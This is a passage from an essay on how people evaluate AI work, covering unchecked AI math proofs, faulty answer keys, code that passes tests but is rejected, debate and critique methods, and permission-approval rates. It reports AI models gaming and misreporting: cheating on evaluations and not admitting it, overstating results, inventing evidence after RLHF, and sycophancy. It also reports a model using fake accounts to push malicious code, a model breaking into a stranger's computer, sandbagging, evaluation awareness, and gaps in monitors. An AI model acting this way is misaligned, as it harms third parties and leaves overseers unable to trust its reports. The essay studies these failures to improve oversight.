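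For some purposes, it is enough to know that a result is true. Mathematicians have proved thousands of theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding why the hypothesis is true. But someone who wants to know which ideas in the proof are new, or whether they would work on another problem, has to understand it. Mathematicians had trouble doing this with the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," but that the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

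People also rely on understanding a proof when it has no formal version. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, and only some had Lean proofs. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

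Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were corrected or withdrawn, but this is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because people hadn't read them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, his specialty, and only one of the seven he found relevant had a formal check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

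Producing the results was quick by comparison. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. He argues that the model must check its own work fairly well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract hostile readers, but weaker for an obscure manuscript that nobody has read.

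Earlier models were much less reliable. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. After consulting experts, OpenAI thought six attempts by a newer internal model were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. A confident tone didn't show that a proof was valid, and even an expert's first impression wasn't always enough to tell.

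OpenAI has since been more cautious with one result. It says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists, who first want to be convinced that it is correct, decide what to do with it. Withholding the proof keeps others from relying on it if it is wrong, but it also means that thousands of potential readers cannot check it for mistakes.

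### When the model is better than the answer key

Many questions have a single numerical answer that someone can work out in advance, which makes marking trivial if the answer key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from experts across theoretical physics. As far as the researchers knew, none of the answers had been published, and a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average.

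The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

This will happen more often as models improve. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model gets right and $e$ the share on which the key is wrong. Suppose the model and the key make independent errors and never give the same wrong answer. They disagree whenever at least one of them is wrong, and the model is the one that is right in a share

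$$\frac{a e}{1 - a + a e}$$

of those disagreements. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model that gets half of them right will be right in 9% of its disagreements with the key. A model that gets 90% right will be right in 47%, and one that gets 98% right will be right in 83%. That last model would score only 88% by the faulty key. An evaluator who marks a weak student can assume that the key is right, but with a very strong model the evaluator has to recheck the key whenever the two disagree.

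Checking only the disagreements misses any mistake that the answer key and the model share. This could have happened in TheoPhysEval, because some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. Two problems were also ambiguous. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that their wording hadn't fully specified the conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accepted the different conventions that the agents had used. The one problem that no model solved also depended partly on an unusual reading of its terms.

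The key also took a lot of expert time to make. One problem about black holes took a physicist about a day, even though the physicist had co-written the paper it was based on. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before today's agents existed. Marking the model's answer is quick only because an expert has already solved the problem. Without a key, recalculating the answer to check it would cost far more than the $3 spent producing it.

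An expert may be able to find an error without recalculating everything, but this gets harder as models improve. On the black hole problem, two of the weaker agents used formulas for five dimensions when the question had four, which Chandra and colleagues think an expert would easily notice. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the question, so an evaluator would have to compare the data with the question to find the error.

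### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which can cover many cases in seconds. But tests check only what the people writing them thought to include. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. It found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

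In the study, four experienced maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. LeadDev reports that the researchers mixed in changes written by people without telling the maintainers which were which. Maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good human work too, so METR used the human-written changes as a baseline. The figure of one half already allows for that inconsistency.

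Many of the rejected changes passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, so their faults were more than stylistic. Osmani's example of a pause that hides a timing fault is this kind of mistake, since a test that runs the program only once could easily accept it.

METR warns against treating its result as a limit on what agents can do. A human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, but the agents had only one attempt. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current agents are much better. Maintainers today could reject a considerably smaller share of passing changes, though nobody can infer that share from the test scores alone.

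Tests can also reject good work. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to check one specific change, so the test can reject a different solution that works just as well. If so, the tests have a false rejection rate as well as a false acceptance rate, and a benchmark score doesn't reveal either. OpenAI adds that these flaws are now easier to find because models can help look for them. Someone still has to decide whether the test or the program is wrong, just as the physicists had to decide whether their answer key or the model was wrong.

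### Research papers without an answer key

Open-ended research has no answer key or test to run, so conferences depend on peer reviewers, but reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested their consistency in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

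Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe those experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

They therefore asked better-informed judges. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

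The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed approaches close to the authors' own. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. A reader would have to judge whether the data could have answered the question, and checking the code would not settle that.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. But AI reviewers that the agents consulted while writing raised many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance, so prejudice probably doesn't explain the verdicts. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't easily evaluate more, because experts on each paper's exact question needed days to review it.

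Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies trends in AI, used a more objective measure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The group asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. Epoch AI could measure the real gain by running the models' methods, but the models' write-ups overstated their results, so someone who had only the write-ups would have overrated the methods.

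A formal proof is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a calculation that nobody has done before is about as hard as doing it. Checking research can take experts in the subject days of work. A developer can make some outputs easier to check, for instance by asking for a Lean proof along with a theorem, but can't do the same for a conclusion about how patients behave.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

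If evaluators rely on how an output reads, training may make their job harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People with only a few minutes for each output judged whether the models' outputs from before and after this training were correct.

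After the models were trained, people approved more of their outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. The trained models had learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators tried.

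Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the training rewarded approval, so a convincing mistake earned the same reward as a right answer. The experiment used small models that are now old, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. Developers today also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This removes the incentive to be convincing rather than correct on those problems, but the incentive remains wherever the reward depends on someone's impression of the answer.

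A model can also defend a mistake in conversation. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. Some tried to validate its answers by checking facts, pointing out contradictions or disagreeing. The model often responded by arguing harder for its recommendation, with more data and a more confident or apologetic tone. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They analysed conversations with only one model, from 2023, so the study can't show how often newer models do this. But it is a good reason to check an answer mainly against independent evidence, such as the company's accounts, rather than by questioning the model that wrote it.

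Looking for outside evidence doesn't always help, though. In *Confirmation Bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They may have more easily noticed pages that agreed with an answer they already half believed.

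Evaluators also have good reason to trust a system that is usually right, which makes its errors hard to catch. If a model is right nine times out of ten, an evaluator who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time but will accept every false output. To do better, the evaluator needs evidence strong enough to justify overruling the model.

### Sources, critiques and debate

The simplest aid is a source that the evaluator can open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. For the warfarin leaflet, a link to the official drug information would therefore be more useful than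 a paragraph on why the draft is accurate.

An earlier experiment led by Chenglei Si, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found the same weakness in explanations. People who checked claims with a model's explanation were about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and they were faster. But when the explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it and so misjudged the claim.

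AI critiques work differently, because they give the evaluator a specific fault to confirm or dismiss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports. They mainly helped by rejecting bad criticisms, which is easier than finding a bug unaided. OSVERIFY, the proof filter, also relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

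A critique helps only if someone acts on it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received accurate criticism through dozens of revisions, but mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A person reading that criticism could have told them to start again.

A critic weaker than the model it judges may also reject good work. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes a mathematician who asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new results. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have been right, or it may have rejected the result because a solution to such a famous problem seemed implausible. A general verdict like this gives the evaluator nothing specific to check, whereas a critique that identifies the line and step that fail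 is useful even when the critic is often wrong.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge needs to assess only the points in dispute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters had the text and could quote from it, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

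Part of that gain came from getting information about the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, made a fairer comparison, this time with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The second debater therefore seems to help more than extra information alone would.

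The advantage of debate is less certain when no text is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate on every task when they saw a debate than when they heard from only one side. Debate also improved on judges answering alone when the debaters had read a passage that the judge hadn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. Recchia and colleagues tested human participants and found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried. In one study, however, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy in the cases where the AI system was wrong.

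These results suggest that debate works best when a judge can settle the dispute by looking something up. If two models disagree about whether a leaflet mentions ibuprofen, one can quote the sentence and the hospital editor can find it on the page. But neither model can quote anything that settles whether patients will understand that sentence, so the editor may choose the model that argues better.

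## What reviewers can and cannot see about safety

A reviewer checking an AI system's work for safety may be judging three different things. The output may contain something harmful, such as a leaflet that tells patients to take a double dose of warfarin after missing one. The output may look good but have a hidden fault, as when a hospital web page works but lets strangers download the patient list. Or the system may have done harm while producing the output. For example, an agent writing a leaflet might open patient records without permission, and the leaflet could still be identical to one from an agent that followed the rules.

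Reading the output works best for finding harmful content, because the harm is in the text itself. It works less well for finding hidden faults in a program, which may appear only when someone attacks it, and it reveals almost nothing about how the AI behaves.

### Disagreement about harmful content

Some people don't see harm even when it is in the text itself. Researchers have often collected a few ratings of each text and kept the majority's label. For DICES, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead collected dozens of safety ratings per conversation and recorded details such as each rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Users of the data can check whether disagreement is random or related to raters' demographic groups.

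In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, judge the safety of about 1,000 AI-generated images. The groups differed significantly in how severe they thought the harms were, and the differences varied with the type of harm. The raters as a whole also judged the images quite differently from experts trained on safety policies, so a few trained experts may be a poor substitute for a varied panel.

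Averaging ratings can hide a warning given by the people most at risk. Suppose 100 people rate a leaflet that tells warfarin patients to stop eating leafy vegetables. Ten raters eat these vegetables every day, and eight of the ten mark the advice as harmful because a sudden change in diet alters the drug's effect. Only four of the other 90 object, so the leaflet passes easily, with 12% objecting. A harmless leaflet could get the same 12% if a dozen raters misread the question.

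A small panel may include no one from the affected group, and so miss their warning. If a tenth of the available raters belong to that group, three raters picked at random will include none of them 73% of the time.

Breaking the ratings down by group helps, but ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and a group that objects isn't always right. The reasons for the objections matter more than how many there are, and one objection that a pharmacist confirms should be enough to stop the leaflet. If a group finds the wording disrespectful, the hospital has to decide how much weight to give the people the wording might offend.

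Some harm appears only over a whole conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model might answer the first question properly, then give dangerous information after the user rewords the request several times. A reviewer who sees each reply separately could approve most of them.

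### Security faults in working code

A program can do everything its user asked and still be unsafe. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 10.5% of all tasks. About five in six of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

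The researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, so the share of flawed code in ordinary work is probably much lower. Claude 4 Sonnet is also several generations old. But the gap between 61% and 10.5% shows that a user learns little about security from seeing that a program works. METR's finding that maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass their tests describes a separate problem, because a maintainer could also accept a vulnerable change.

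Reviewers often miss security flaws unless they are looking for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that contained a vulnerability. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve on that, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. The experiment didn't use code written by today's AI agents, so the detection rates may not apply to their code, but the instruction is easy to give.

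AI agents make review harder because they usually explain their own work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI. They argue that a reviewer who reads an agent's account of what it did and why will tend to accept it, which makes the review less independent. They also expect an agent's blind spots to spread into the project's tests over time, since the agent writes those too. The analysis relies on public documents and methods from industries such as aviation, and it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss.

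Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when it built an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the developers also gave it the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human reviewers could likewise examine a change before reading the agent's explanation.

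### Conduct that doesn't show in the output

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

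The flag is the same string however the model gets it, so a reviewer has to read the record of the model's actions to find out what happened. Reading a few records might not be enough, because a reviewer who picked three of the 43 runs at random would have had a 48% chance of seeing only clean ones.

Reviewers can't rely on a model to admit that it broke the rules. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five broke rules or took forbidden shortcuts (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When the testers asked about this afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Stronger models weren't more likely to cheat, which AISI takes to mean that training matters more than ability.

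The records of more than 2,000 runs were far too long for people to read in full, so UK AISI used another model as a monitor to search them for cheating and had people review the results. The monitor may have missed some cases, so UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. In practice, people who review conduct depend on a monitor whose misses are hard to count.

### What a near-constant yes implies

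Another way to supervise conduct is to make the agent ask permission before it acts. Claude Code can do this before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If ten requests in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the thousand. Someone who rejects 1% at random without reading anything has the same approval rate but on average lets through 9.9 of the ten dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, somebody has to plant requests they know are dangerous.

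Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through each session. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests, so testers late in a session were only slightly more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject any command.

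The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only six that it had missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, raising the block rate by about half a percentage point. The testers added almost nothing as a second safeguard, although giving their approval might well have made them feel responsible for the result.

The study may make people look worse than they are. Anthropic wanted to show that its automatic check was safe enough to replace the requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, and a programmer with a production database at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions.

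The automatic check isn't reliable enough to replace human reviewers. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users do object when the question is larger, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or purpose rather than safety, but they show that the same users can read a request and refuse it. Users may think more carefully about a few questions on what the agent intends to do than about a hundred on single commands. But a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command that nobody planned.

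### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experienced testers sometimes notice something wrong that they can't yet describe. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company released the update and then withdrew it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user rather than be honest or give good advice.

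Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, along with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the new version, so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had already discussed, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

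OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

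The good ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring users' approval. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it was more informative than another favourable rating. Reading replies one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem either, since encouragement is often the right response to one person's plan and becomes sycophancy when the model encourages almost everyone.

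This case is good evidence that informal judgement can pick up something that metrics miss, but much weaker evidence that it should overrule them, because the case doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Suppose a company makes 40 updates, of which four are bad, and its testers are uneasy about three of the bad ones and 12 of the good ones. Their unease would be right in only three of 15 cases, but people would remember those three and have no reason to write about the other 12.

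OpenAI also wrote its account after it knew what had happened, when a vague remark about tone could look like a warning. The metrics failed partly because none of them measured sycophancy, so a company could reasonably conclude that it needed a better test. OpenAI added one to its release process. It also promised to let qualitative concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

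Testers' unease can be useful even if most of their warnings are false alarms. If a company spends a few days after each warning finding out what feels wrong, the 12 false alarms in the example take up a few weeks in total, whereas cancelling the update each time would mean losing 12 good updates.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a hospital sets up a chatbot for patients on warfarin. Reviewers read 300 of its answers and find nothing harmful. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance that all $n$ answers in a sample are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

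$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no harmful answers in a sample of $n$, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 300 clean answers, the bound is 1%. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year, 500 harmful answers would still be consistent with the reviewers finding none in their sample.

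| Clean answers | Failure rates ruled out | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

The bound assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share $s$ of failures, the bound rises to $3/(ns)$. Reviewers who catch half of harmful answers and find none among 300 can rule out only rates above 2%. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they could rule out only rates above about 7%.

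It also assumes that the checks are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred answers to ten versions of the same 30 questions may be worth little more than 30 checks, which would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If the chatbot fails mainly when patients write in broken English at night, a sample of neatly typed questions from staff, however large, provides almost no evidence about that failure.

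Slow human review makes these limits worse. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week in the company's monitoring of its own coding agents. At that speed, 300 would take ten weeks. The summaries come from a layered system, so they are presumably not a random sample, and the rule of three would not apply to them directly. A sample of suspicious cases is better for finding failures, but reviewers can't use it to estimate how common failures are.

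*Red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, has the same strength and weakness. In an afternoon, a skilled tester who asks the chatbot about overdoses in twenty different ways may find a failure that would not show up in 3,000 ordinary questions. But if the tester finds nothing, the hospital can't calculate how reassured it should be, because that depends on the tester's skill.

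### When a model suspects a test

Larger samples don't help if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Thirty thousand tests without a failure would then show only that failures are rare in tests.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

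A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and neither proves that it would have acted differently otherwise. To look for a link to behaviour, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Without those details, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

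A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better to pass. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer during a hacking exercise, apparently believing that the machine was part of the exercise. The model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might belong to an unrelated third party.

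AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. More realistic tests could help settle this, because as tests become harder to distinguish from real work, the newer models' lead should hold if training is the reason and shrink if awareness is. UK AISI has acknowledged in earlier work that awareness and a limited number of test scenarios restrict what its results can show.

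Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models is low, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), judged that this conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

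The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and they say the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public report. Jurkovic and colleagues base their agreement mainly on the limits of current models, so it gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

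## The skills of a good evaluator and how to test them

A sample in which reviewers find no faults is stronger evidence if those reviewers notice a large share of faults, and some reviewers notice far more than others. A hospital can't easily identify the better reviewers from their CVs. *Peer Review* describes a study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well a journal's reviewers performed. It makes more sense to look for skills that someone can watch the evaluator use.

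| Skill | What it looks like in the leaflet editor |
|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | Notices that a draft leaves out the warning about ibuprofen |
| Knowing how models fail | Looks up every reference, because models sometimes invent them |
| Stating a standard first | Writes down what a leaflet must contain before opening the drafts |
| Giving checkable reasons | Names the wrong sentence and a source that contradicts it |
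| Calibration | Is right about 80% of the time when 80% sure |
| Sustained attention | Reads the nineteenth draft as carefully as the second |
| Willingness to reject | Turns down a beautifully written draft that has a serious fault |

### Noticing what is missing and what models get wrong

Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each one. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the judge wrongly reported something, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also suggests that omissions are especially hard to identify.

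Evaluators can notice an omission only if they know what should be there, so skill at spotting omissions transfers poorly from one field to another. A pharmacist who would immediately spot a missing ibuprofen warning might not notice that a psychology study has no control group.

But subject knowledge isn't enough. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct them adequately, according to Epocrates. The doctors presumably knew the medicine, so they may have read too quickly or trusted the drafts too much.

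Evaluators also need to know where models tend to make mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems' errors are unlike human ones and may be hard for reviewers to identify. For example, a model may invent a perfectly formatted source, while a careless person is more likely to misquote a real one.

Practice seems to help with this. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) randomly assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to four ways of writing reports. One group evaluated and revised whole drafts by an AI. A second had the AI evaluate their drafts. A third accepted or rejected the AI's edits one by one. The fourth worked without AI. After four reports, the 639 students who completed the study looked for 12 planted errors in an AI-written report, without AI help.

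Students who had practised on whole drafts caught 61% of the errors, compared with 51% to 53% for the other groups. The advantage appeared for all three types of error and was numerically largest for fabricated citations. Judging single edits didn't help, perhaps because the AI had already selected the passages that needed attention. An evaluator who can spot these errors could use the skill in many fields, since an invented reference in law looks much like one in medicine. But the skill needs updating whenever new models make different mistakes.

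### Standards, reasons and confidence

An evaluator's idea of a fault can change with the work they see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories. When one category became rarer and participants got no feedback on their answers, they began to include more borderline items in it. Similarly, an editor who rarely sees a dangerous leaflet may start to treat clumsy sentences as serious faults.

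An editor who writes a standard in advance can return to it later, although those experiments didn't test whether this prevents the drift. The evidence is more direct for the related habit of reaching a verdict before seeing the AI's. Fan and Chang cite research in which this reduced people's over-reliance on AI advice, though participants disliked the effort. Anyone can adopt either habit in any field, but only someone who knows about warfarin can write a good standard for the leaflet.

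When evaluators give reasons, someone else can check whether they found a real fault. Fan and Chang counted an error as caught only if the student's explanation identified it, so marking the right passage for the wrong reason did not count. The habit of explaining a rejection also carries over to other subjects, but the explanation usually depends on knowledge of the subject.

Calibration helps a colleague decide which verdicts need a second look. People's general feelings about their work are a poor substitute. In Fan and Chang's study, students' satisfaction with their work had almost no correlation (0.015) with the share of errors they caught. Confidence in a particular verdict is sometimes more useful, as it was for the researchers in TASTE after discussion, but not for the journal editors who judged research pitches. Kahneman and Klein warn about confidence in irregular environments,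 which is a good reason to measure calibration again in each new field.

### Why people miss rare faults

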